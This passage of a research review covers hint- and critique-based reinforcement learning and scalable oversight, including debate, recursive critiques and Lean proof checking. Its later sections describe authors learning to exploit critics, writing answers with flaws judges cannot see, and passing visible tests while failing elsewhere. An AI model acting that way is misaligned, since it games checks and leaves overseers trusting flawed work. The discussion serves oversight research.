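| Easy to hard with updated pass rates, ending with problems solved 2 to 4 times in 8 | 65.9% |
| The same, then 100 more updates on problems solved 1 to 3 times in 8 | 64.1% |

Staying with medium problems was hardly better than not selecting problems at all. Moving on to slightly harder ones gave the best result in every run, and moving on to even harder ones undid the gain. But the best and worst results differ by less than two points. The best model had also practised on easier problems along the way, so the harder ones may not account for all of its improvement.

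Pass rates measured before training soon go out of date. Of the 270 tracked problems that started at medium difficulty, only 56 were still in that range at the end. Some of this movement is noise, since a pass rate estimated from 32 attempts has a standard error of about 9 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. The order fixed before training still scored 65.2%, so an outdated ranking is much better than an uninformative one.

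### What a critique adds on a hard task

Unlike a method of choosing tasks, a critique can help an author learn from a task it never solves, because the critique changes the author's chance of success. If a critique raises that chance from 0.02 to 0.20, the chance that a group of attempts includes both successes and failures rises from 0.15 to 0.83.

The same help can be counterproductive on a medium-difficulty task. If the author solves it half the time and a critique raises that rate to 95%, the chance of a mixed group, with both successes and failures, falls from 99% to 34%. This is the main argument for giving help only after the author has failed.

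Most experiments on this question use hints, not critiques. A hint gives information about how to solve the task, and researchers often write it from a reference solution before training. A critique responds to a particular attempt. Both can turn a group of failed attempts into a mix of failures and successes, so the hint experiments are useful evidence about when to help and how much to reveal. However, a hint written in advance can't point out the specific mistake a model made in its attempt.

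### Giving the least help that works

*GHPO* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) adds the first 25% of a reference solution to a problem if every attempt at it fails. If the model still fails at later stages of training, the hint grows to 50% and then 75% of the solution. *GHPO* gives no hints in the first 20 training steps, when many answers fail only because they are in the wrong format.

In one GHPO example, the model had to find how many whole-number lengths the third side of a triangle can have if the other two sides are 5 and 7. (The answer is nine, from 3 to 11.) The model kept failing, so GHPO added the first half of the written solution.

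Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 18,300 difficult problems and tested without hints. Its average score on six tests was 40.9% with plain GRPO, 41.5% when it trained on easier problems first, and 42.2% when it also got half the solution to every hard problem. GHPO, which adapts the help to the model's failures, worked better than this fixed amount of help, with an average score of 44.2%.

*Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses three tiers of hints that give ideas before steps. For the triangle problem, a knowledge hint might be that any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. A planning hint might be to find the shortest and longest possible third side, and a solution hint might give the first calculation, that the third side must be less than 5 + 7 = 12.

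Scaf-GRPO gives no hints for the first 15% of training. After that, if all eight attempts at a problem fail, the model tries again with hints, which are grouped into tiers with four levels of detail each. It starts with the most abstract hint and gets a little more detail after each failure. The first successful attempt ends the search and replaces one of the eight failures, so GRPO has one right answer to compare with seven wrong ones. The hint stays in the model's input when GRPO updates the model on that attempt.

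The researchers removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The scores are Qwen2.5-Math-7B's averages over seven maths tests, which it took without hints.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No hints | 45.2% |
| Hints from the first step of training | 46.2% |
| Everything in a tier at once | 47.7% |
| Knowledge and planning hints only | 48.0% |
| Solution hints only | 48.4% |
| Full method | 50.9% |

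Scaf-GRPO also beat plain GRPO by 2.7 to 3.9 points on four other models. Giving hints from the start lost most of the benefit. Zhang, Wu and colleagues suggest that the model would have overcome many early failures by itself and that early hints made it dependent. Starting hints anywhere from 10% to 40% of the way through training made little difference, with scores between 49.5% and 50.9%.

These differences are less certain than they look because two of the seven tests have only 30 problems each, and the model answered each problem once. Eight problems on those two tests account for 3.8 points of the 4.7-point gap between giving hints from the start and using the full method.

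Other papers use similar rules. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes five levels of hint, from the core concept to the complete solution, and uses the lowest level at which the model succeeds. For search agents, *InfoFlow* (2025) gives a hint when an agent has taken five turns without finishing, so the agent gets help before the attempt has failed.

### Results from rival teams

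Hint-based training has done less well when other researchers tested it. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that Scaf-GRPO did no better than plain GRPO on the training problems they used. Average maths scores were 21.5% for Scaf-GRPO and 21.9% for plain GRPO on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and 41.0% and 41.1% on a Qwen model with 7 billion.

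StepHint gives the author the opening steps of a solution, at several lengths. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Stepwise Hints Enhance Reinforcement Learning to Reason*, designed it partly for near misses, in which one small mistake ruins an otherwise correct solution. But the opening steps may be the easy ones. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) compares StepHint, set to reveal the first quarter of the steps, with hints about the step where the author is most likely to get stuck. StepHint scored 58.8% on average, and the hints about the sticking point scored 62.6%. A critic that can find the author's actual mistake would have the same advantage.

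Long hints can also do harm. In *ADHint*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Plain GRPO averaged 56.5%, GHPO 51.8% and StepHint 25.6%. The reference solutions were about 3,100 tokens (word fragments) long, compared with a few hundred in earlier datasets, so the hints contained far more text in another model's style. Training crashed for some of the older methods, and in those cases the researchers used the last version saved before the crash.

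All of these comparisons come from teams promoting a competing method, and a team may tune its own method more carefully than its rivals'. Still, the comparisons show that revealing part of a solution after failure does not reliably beat plain GRPO.

### Help the author won't have later

A model can learn to solve problems with hints without getting better at solving them alone. When Zhang, Tan and colleagues put attempts with and without hints into the same GRPO group, the reward kept rising for attempts with hints but collapsed for those without.

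To see why, suppose a model makes four unaided attempts and gets one right, then makes four with a hint and gets three right. GRPO gives all four right answers the same advantage, so three quarters of the reinforcement goes to attempts that began with text the model didn't write. In this example, ADHint doubles the advantage of the unaided success and cuts that of each hinted success by a third. It also halves the penalty for each unaided failure and makes the penalty for the hinted failure 1.5 times as large.

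This correction raised the average score from 57.7% to 58.6%, a much smaller gain than one would expect from the collapse in training reward. Even the uncorrected version beat plain GRPO.

ADHint reveals less of the solution as the author improves. The share revealed is proportional to the author's current failure rate on the problem, up to a maximum of about 20% for image questions. An author that fails three quarters of its unaided attempts sees about 15% of the solution, and one that always succeeds sees almost none. Higher and lower maximums both gave worse results. Reducing hints on a fixed schedule instead lowered the score from 58.6% to 57.6%.

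With GHPO and Scaf-GRPO, the author stops getting help on a problem once it solves that problem alone. Zhang, Wu and colleagues counted the problems that their models first solved with a hint and later solved alone. The smallest Qwen model had 2,670, compared with 1,123 that went from failure to success under plain GRPO. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B the counts were much closer, at 483 and 434. Luck inflates all these counts, because an author that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, and may then solve it later without having learned anything.

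Another way to prevent dependence is to reward the helper for advice the author could have done without. In a method called HiLL, Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints. It reads one of the author's failed attempts and a reference solution, which makes it closer to a critic than the prepared hints in GHPO and Scaf-GRPO. They measure hint reliance by comparing how likely the author is to write the same successful solution with and without the hint:

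reliance = log(probability with the hint) − log(probability without it)

Averaged over the successful solutions, reliance sets a lower limit on the author's unaided success rate:

unaided success rate ≥ hinted success rate × e^(−reliance)

If the author succeeds half the time with a hint and average reliance is 1, it must succeed at least 18% of the time without the hint. If reliance is 3, that minimum falls to 2%. This limit describes the author before it learns from the attempt, so it doesn't prove that low-reliance hints teach more. It also means that a hint that greatly raises the success rate can't have low reliance. For example, raising success from 2% to 20% requires an average reliance of at least log(10), or about 2.3.

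The reward for a hint is therefore the chance of a mixed group multiplied by a factor that shrinks as reliance grows. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the length of the solution, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly. Hints also became shorter and less specific under this reliance penalty. For one geometry problem, the model trained without the penalty wrote 108 words that set up the algebra, and the author then succeeded 38% of the time. The model trained with it wrote 18 words recommending a general strategy, and the author succeeded 13% of the time.

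The less helpful hints produced better authors. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, average maths scores were 21.9% with plain GRPO, 23.7% with hints and no reliance penalty, and 24.6% with hints and the penalty. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scores were 41.1%, 42.7% and 44.2%. Each training step with hints took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long as with plain GRPO, so plain GRPO training could have run for more steps in the same time. The penalty did not stop every hint from leaking the answer. One of the general hints gives the length of a diagonal as "just above 25", and the exact answer is 25.

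Some methods need less preparation. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) gives the author a list of its own wrong answers to the problem. This requires no reference solution, and it may avoid the copying that Verma found in models that saw their failed programs, because the list contains short answers rather than full attempts. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) has a model read the failed attempt and the correct answer, then write a one-sentence hint that doesn't reveal the answer.

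### What the critic should practise on

A critic can learn from easy planted errors, the author's natural errors, subtle errors in nearly correct work, and work with no errors. Planted errors are convenient because the developer knows where they are. But if the critic is trained with GRPO, it learns nothing from errors it always finds, for the same reason that an author learns nothing from a task it always solves.

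Farrag's code reviewers caught 99.2% of bugs, most of them planted. If they had that chance of catching each bug, only 6% of groups of eight reviews would be mixed, with some reviews catching the bug and others missing it. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B caught 17% of Qwen3-32B's wrong maths answers. If it had that chance of catching each wrong answer, 77% of groups would be mixed. The real figures would be lower, since a critic may catch some mistakes every time and miss others every time.

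Planted errors can also be too uniform. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes 20,000 errors planted using templates to train a model that checks reasoning step by step. The researchers cut back the most frequent kinds so that they would not dominate. To get more realistic errors, *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had models write flawed solutions, which experts reviewed and sometimes rewrote.

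Even realistic planted errors may not teach a model to correct itself. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) studied the mistakes its models made, planted similar ones in 20% of the training solutions, and left the rest correct. The models were trained to recognise and correct these errors, but did not learn to correct their own. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports better results from reinforcement learning. Models that practised answering after planted mistakes were 43% more accurate, in relative terms, when their input contained their own earlier errors.

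The difference may arise because reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own recoveries, while the other method trains it to imitate recoveries someone else wrote. The tasks and models also differed. Both experiments trained authors rather than critics, so they provide only indirect evidence about critics. Researchers could adapt the design of *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025), in which one setting controls the share of training examples that contain a single planted error. Varying that share when training a critic would show how much sound work its training data should include.

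A critic that sees only flawed work can score perfectly by objecting to everything. *VeriPhy* (2026) shows a milder version of this in a critic that looks for physical errors in video clips. The researchers gave it written lessons based on flaws it had missed. Lessons from the first 25 clips helped it find more flaws, but lessons from another 92 clips only changed which flaws it found. Its claims per clip rose from 9.5 with no lessons to 15.1 after the first set and 16.7 after the second. Some of the extra claims may have been valid, but training on sound work would discourage unfounded ones.

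The share of sound work also affects how far to trust the critic's confidence. Suppose half of its training examples are flawed and its probabilities are accurate for that mix. If it gives a piece an 80% chance of being flawed, the odds are 4 to 1. For an author with a 95% pass rate, sound work outnumbers flawed work 19 to 1, so the odds should be 4 to 19, or a 17% chance. A developer can therefore train the critic on plenty of flawed work and correct its probabilities afterwards, as long as the flaws in training are similar to the author's.

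A strong author's critic needs practice on subtle errors in otherwise correct work, and the author's own failures are the best source. When those are scarce, the developer can plant subtle errors in the author's correct answers. ECHO's reward, which favours critiques that lead to a full score, serves a similar purpose.

### A schedule for three authors

Three hypothetical authors have pass rates of 5%, 50% and 95%. Each author tries each of its 1,000 tasks eight times and, to keep the arithmetic simple, has the same chance of success on every task.

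| Result of the eight attempts | 5% author | 50% author | 95% author |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 663 tasks | 4 tasks | 0 tasks |
| Mixed | 337 tasks | 992 tasks | 337 tasks |
| All right | 0 tasks | 4 tasks | 663 tasks |

The weakest author learns nothing from 663 tasks. If critiques raise its chance of success on these tasks to 0.20, eight more attempts at each will produce about 552 mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures. Using those attempts on new tasks of the same difficulty would produce only 223 mixed groups, but using them on tasks the author solves half the time would produce 658. The developer should therefore look for easier tasks first and save critiques for hard tasks from which the author can learn something it can't learn from easier ones.

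The middling author almost never fails all eight attempts, so a critic that helps only after complete failure would rarely be used. If the critic commented on every attempt and raised the success rate to 0.95, the number of groups with both passes and failures would fall from 992 to 337. This argument for training without critiques at this level assumes pass-or-fail rewards. However, ECHO critiques every attempt and beat plain GRPO on both pass-or-fail tasks and tasks with partial scores, so training without critiques is not clearly best.

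The strongest author needs harder tasks. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that removing the training problems their model had solved eight times out of eight raised its average score from 46.2% to 48.8%. Removing half of the problems it sometimes solved as well raised the score to 50.9%, but removing all of them lowered it to 45.2%. An author therefore should not train only on problems it has never solved. If no harder tasks exist, a more detailed score can distinguish between right answers, as the rubrics based on excellent answers did in *Chasing the Tail*.

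| Author | What to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Add tasks that it solves 20 to 80% of the time | Favouring mixed results tested; this exact range inferred |
| 5% | Wait until at least 10% of training is done, then help only after eight failures | Tested with hints on maths; mixed results |
| 5% | Start with general advice and add detail only if it fails | Tested with hints on maths |
| 5% | Base the advice on a failed attempt and penalise reliance | Tested on two small models |
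| 5% | Train the critic on the author's most common errors and on sound work | Inferred |
| 50% | Train without critiques when rewards are pass or fail | Inferred |
| 50% | Move towards tasks that it solves 25 to 50% of the time | Tested on one small model |
| 50% | Train the critic on the author's recent right and wrong answers | Retraining on recent work tested; this mix inferred |
| 95% | Drop tasks that it always solves, but keep some that it sometimes solves | Tested on one model |
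| 95% | Train the critic on subtle errors and plenty of sound work | Inferred |
| 95% | Flag work only when the corrected probability of a flaw is high | Inferred |

The tests in the table mostly used maths problems and models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A developer who follows the schedule also has to keep measuring pass rates, and eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate on a single task. An author that solves a task 20% of the time will fail all eight attempts about one time in six, and under the rule it would then get help it doesn't need. Pooling similar tasks, as Koyluoglu does, gives a steadier estimate without extra attempts.

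## Can critics help people oversee models stronger than themselves?

A strong model's work is already good on average, so raising the average does little to help a person who has to decide whether to rely on it. The danger is an occasional serious flaw in work that looks sound. The field of scalable oversight studies how people or weaker models could supervise AI work they couldn't judge unaided, and critics are one of its main tools.

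### What a missed flaw costs

Suppose a weak author and a strong author each produce 1,000 pieces of work. The weak author's work includes 500 flawed pieces, and a critic with a detection rate of 0.68 finds 340 of them. The strong author's work includes 20 flawed pieces, and the critic's detection rate falls to 0.17, so it finds three or four. Measured by the number of flawed pieces found, the critic is about 100 times as useful on the weak author's work.

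But the count treats all flaws as equally harmful and assumes that nobody would have found them without the critic. A better measure is

harm avoided = flaws found × share that no other check would catch × harm per flaw

The table applies it to the two authors, with illustrative values for harm and for the other checks.

| Harm per flaw (weak, strong) | Caught by other checks anyway (weak, strong) | Harm avoided, weak author | Harm avoided, strong author |
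|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0%, 0% | 340 | 3.4 |
| 1, 50 | 0%, 0% | 340 | 170 |
| 1, 1 | 90%, 10% | 34 | 3.1 |
| 1, 50 | 90%, 10% | 34 | 153 |

The critic prevents more harm on the strong author's work only in the last row, where the flaws in that work are both more harmful and harder to catch by other means. Both conditions are plausible, because people tend to give strong models more important work, and a quick read or a software test will catch many of a weak author's mistakes. But if the two authors do the same job, a missed flaw may be equally harmful whoever made it.

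Even in the last row, the critic misses 16 or 17 of the strong author's 20 flawed pieces. If it raises no false alarms, the share of flawed work among the pieces it approves falls from 50% to 24% for the weak author, but only from 2.0% to 1.7% for the strong one. The critic's approval therefore gives an overseer almost no reason to trust the strong author's work more. An overseer who sees three confirmed flaws also can't tell how many others the critic missed.

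### Early experiments with human reviewers

OpenAI's 2022 study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested critics on summaries of a single aspect of a text. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and a critique pointed out that the story was set in a video game. People who saw eight critiques of each summary found 50% more flaws than people without help, and took only slightly longer. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help.

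Some of the extra criticism could have come from reviewers accepting bad suggestions. To check this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Reviewers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. This 18-point difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. The summaries' writers judged about the same share of the reviewers' criticisms valid in both cases (71% with help and 73% without). Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the flaws, on a task that takes a person about ten minutes.

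Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster. This seems to conflict with the fall in detection on maths problems. The results may differ because the maths experiments held the verifier fixed while the model writing the solutions became stronger, whereas here the critic and the writer grew together. The researchers saw no strong reason to think the trend would always hold.

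They also found that a model could often detect that a summary was flawed without being able to describe the flaw. To measure this gap, they used the model in two ways to choose the better of two summaries. In one, the model predicted which summary was less likely to have a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each, and a person judged how serious the criticisms were. The predictions led to better choices than the critiques, and the gap did not shrink in larger models.

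The gap might mean that models detect flaws they don't report. But the researchers point out that a model could also recognise the style of a writer whose summaries are often flawed, without detecting any particular flaw. The gap appeared on logic puzzles, but on addition and reading comprehension the critiques led to better choices than the predictions. A reviewer can still use a prediction without an explanation to decide where to look, but has no specific claim to check.

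Later work moved to harder tasks, such as the code that CriticGPT reviewed. Other researchers tested people on questions where a model outperforms them, which is closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

### Critics of critics

If a critique is too hard for a person to judge, a second critic can review it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 university graduates, who answered maths and English questions on which two Qwen2.5 models generally outperformed them. Some saw two answers from one of the models before giving their own. Others also saw two critiques of those answers by the same model, and a third group also saw two critiques of the critiques. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

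| Test and model size | Person alone | Model alone | Person with answers | With critiques too | With critiques of critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 43.8 | 46.1 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Maths, 72B | 43.8 | 63.3 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 65.6 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People who saw two answers always did better than the model alone, even though they would have done worse without the answers. This is encouraging, but most of the improvement came from the answers rather than the critiques. Adding critiques changed scores by −3 to +8 points, and adding critiques of critiques changed them by −5 to +8. If each test had 64 questions, as in the study's other experiments, each of these changes amounts to at most five questions.

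Wen and colleagues argue that a critique of a critique is easier to judge than the critique itself. Their best evidence comes from experiments in which people wrote all the answers and critiques. On high-school maths, people working alone scored 66%, and those who read two answers and two critiques scored 91%. Part of that gain comes from combining several people's work, since a majority vote among five people working alone scored 82%.

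The experiments with AI answers also leave out the cases that matter most for oversight, which are mistakes the model makes every time, because the researchers removed questions that it always got right or always got wrong. In a separate test, they gave models pairs of answers to compare. Qwen2.5-14B ended up with the right answer 55.5% of the time when one of the two was right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. A second level of critique raised the latter figure only to 1.6%. More layers of criticism are therefore unlikely to catch a mistake that a model makes consistently, at least when the critics are copies of that model.

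### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap between the overseer and the model it oversees. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which

chance that the overseer succeeds = 1 / (1 + 10^((model's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

If the overseer's rating is 400 points lower, it succeeds one time in eleven. These ratings measure skill at the oversight task itself, which may rise faster or slower than general ability. The researchers assume that an overseer's skill stays flat until it reaches a minimum level of general ability, then rises linearly with that ability until it levels off.

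The result most relevant to critics comes from debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a third judges. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable judges picked the right side more often, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. On the fourth, the judge's ability made little difference either. Debaters' ability may have mattered less here than authors' ability did in the maths experiments because each debater has an opponent with a reason to expose its mistakes.

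The estimated success rates are still low. Oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time with a gap of 400 points in general ability, hardly better than guessing between two sides. The rates would be 9% to 14% in three other games, and all four rates would fall further for stronger systems.

These figures already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps between models make each step more likely to succeed, but the chain works only if every step does. A chain of four steps that each succeed 90% of the time works only 66% of the time.

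### Weak critics with strong authors

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* requires less of the weaker model, which only has to suggest a useful direction, such as checking a boundary case. It can leave solving the task and judging the answer to the stronger model. In the main tests, the stronger model wrote an answer, a smaller model criticised it, and the stronger model revised it.

| Test | Author | Critic | First answer | After critique and revision |
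|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Phi-4, 14B | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7% | 75.0% |

Only the first gain is large. The maths gain is two problems out of 60, and the science gain is about three questions out of 198. The maths result is still interesting because the critic could solve only 40% of the problems itself.

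The author never revised without a critique in these tests, so some of the improvement may come from the second pass alone. One comparison suggests that the second pass explains much of the gain on instructions. The researchers looked for critiques that had led the author to spoil a correct answer, then used one of these for all 16 of the author's attempts at the same task. They counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The author solved 77.8% of tasks with no revision, 88.0% with the bad critiques and 90.8% with the ordinary ones. The gain with bad critiques was therefore nearly four fifths of the gain with ordinary ones.

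On science questions, the bad critiques did not improve the score (83.3%, against 83.8% with no revision), while the ordinary ones raised it to 90.4%, so the content of the critique mattered more there. The comparison probably understates how much harm a bad critique can do, because on many tasks no critique had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, so the "bad" critique may have been an ordinary one.

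Revision also takes more computation, since eight attempts with revision require 16 answers from the strong model. Compared fairly, with 16 attempts without revision, critiques still helped with instructions (88.1% against 77.8%) and slightly with science (86.4% against 83.8%), but not with maths (85.0% against 86.7%).

The researchers then used the critiques to train authors to do better without a critic. In each round, the author wrote eight answers to each question, the weak critic commented on them, and the author revised them. A filter kept a critique if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. Training then moved the author's word-by-word predictions when it couldn't see the critique closer to those it made when it could.

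The average score on instructions rose from 61.6% to a best of 68.7%. On separate science questions, a smaller author's score rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. The researchers chose the best scores using the same questions on which they report results, which makes the gains look larger. They also did not compare the method with other ways of training the same authors.

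The filter is a bigger problem for oversight, because applying it requires knowing whether the revised answer is correct. A developer with that information could use it as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a weak critic can train a strong author when nobody knows the right answers. The filter also keeps critiques of answers that were already right, so a critique may have passed without improving the answer.

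An author that improves on average may still make serious mistakes, and general advice doesn't help a person find them. If a critic tells the author to check the boundary cases, the author may find and fix an error, but a person who reads the same advice still doesn't know whether the answer contains one.

### How training can hide flaws

A model rewarded in training for a judge's approval learns to avoid the flaws that the judge can see. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* warns that a model might learn to write answers that look good but contain errors the judge misses. This can happen without any intention to deceive.

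Suppose 80% of an author's answers are sound, 10% have a flaw the judge can see, and 10% have a flaw it can't. The judge approves the sound answers and those with hidden flaws. If training continues until the author writes only answers the judge approves, with the two kinds in the same proportions as before, 89% of its answers will be sound and 11% will have a hidden flaw. The author has improved, but the share of flawed answers the judge catches has fallen from 50% to zero.

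The result is much worse on a task the author can rarely do. Suppose 1% of its answers are sound, 89% have visible flaws and 10% have hidden ones. After the same training, the judge approves every answer, but only 9% are sound. A critic that exposes half of the hidden flaws during training would raise that share to 17%, and the other 83% would have flaws that neither the judge nor the critic can detect.

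These examples are exaggerated, because real training rarely removes every flaw a judge can see. But authors do learn to exploit their critics, as in the Game24 experiment and the maths experiment in which answers became much shorter. The researchers could compare the critics' scores with the correct answers. Without correct answers, people might mistake a rising score for progress.

One precaution is to keep a second critic out of training and use it only for measurement. If the first critic's approval rises and the second's does not, the author model may be learning to satisfy the first critic. This works better if the two critics come from different model families, but even then they miss some of the same errors.

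### Checks that don't depend on the author's skill

A program gets the same result from a software test no matter who wrote it. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it rejects any proof with a missing step, however persuasive.

In a large recent example from mathematics, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on October 6, 2026, announced a broad collection of results from an internal model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the collection contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

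In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs within the first few days, which they consider normal for research mathematics. Together, the withdrawals and repairs come to about 2% of the manuscripts, close to the flaw rate of the strong author in the first example. The true rate may be higher, because experts could not have checked everything in that time. At a week per manuscript, one expert would need about 14 years to check the whole collection.

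Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. Writing a complete Lean proof of the main results would have exposed the sign error, because Lean would have rejected the step that depended on it.

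But Lean checks only the statement in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement but would reject any proof of it. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

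In about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code always covered the main result. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes a similar difference in six papers from December 2026. Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the papers also say that there are infinitely many, which the theorem Lean checked does not cover.

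A person therefore still has to read the statement, even if nobody has to follow the proof. This is usually easy for a Lean expert, but some statements depend on very long definitions. In a recent computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem in algebra, the essential definitions take about 5,600 lines. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof works, since a careless error in a definition would probably have made the theorem false.

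A skilled author may also be better at finding weaknesses in the check itself. Lean had a bug in 2026 that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. A more common weakness is that software tests cover only the inputs someone chose. An author that can see the tests may write a program that passes them and fails on everything else. Tests the author has never seen reduce this risk.

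Formal checking used to require rare expertise, but AI has made it much easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can use to check their own papers. Very large proofs can still need special hardware. When Anthropic asked an expert to examine its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the expert's computer ran out of memory, and they had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

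Most work has no precise statement to check. A program can confirm that a research report's totals add up and that each quotation appears in its source, but a critic or a person has to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

### Where to spend human attention

A reviewer should spend their next hour where it will prevent the most harm. Where that is depends on how many flaws remain after the automatic checks, how likely the reviewer is to find them, how long each piece takes to review and how much harm each flaw would do.

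In the first example, 24% of the weak author's approved pieces are flawed, compared with 1.7% of the strong author's. Suppose a reviewer spends 10 minutes on each of the weak author's pieces and catches 60% of the flaws, but spends 30 minutes on each of the strong author's pieces and catches 30%. An hour of review then finds an average of 0.87 flaws in the weak author's work and 0.01 in the strong author's. Reviewing the strong author's work is the better use of time only if its flaws are at least 87 times as harmful.

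Automatic checks can change this a great deal. If software tests catch 95% of the flaws that the critic missed in the weak author's work, only eight flawed pieces remain among 508. A reviewer then finds about 0.06 flaws per hour, and the strong author's flaws need to be only about six times as harmful. A developer should therefore use automatic checks on weak work wherever possible, or give the task to a stronger author, and save human reviewers for work that the checks can't cover.

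Within the strong author's work, the pieces that the critic flags are a good place to start. If the critic has a false alarm rate of 2%, about 15% of the flagged pieces are flawed, nearly nine times the share among the unflagged ones. But the critic flags only three or four of the 20 flawed pieces, so reviewers should also read the pieces that would do the most harm if wrong, including those that other work depends on. For OpenAI's manuscripts, that means starting with unchecked proofs that other manuscripts rely on, because the sign error did most of its damage through manuscripts that relied on it. Where there is a complete Lean proof, the reviewer can read the statement and definitions and skip the argument.

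Reviewers should also spend some time on a random sample of unflagged work, because this is the most direct way to measure how much the critic misses. If a perfect reviewer reads 300 of these pieces and finds no flaws, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged pieces are flawed. If the reviewer catches only 45% of flaws, as people with AI help did on the misleading summaries, the same result rules out only rates above about 2.2%. A developer can estimate the reviewer's detection rate by planting known flaws in the sample. However, planted flaws may be easier to find than a strong author's own mistakes, in which case the true upper limit on the flaw rate is higher.
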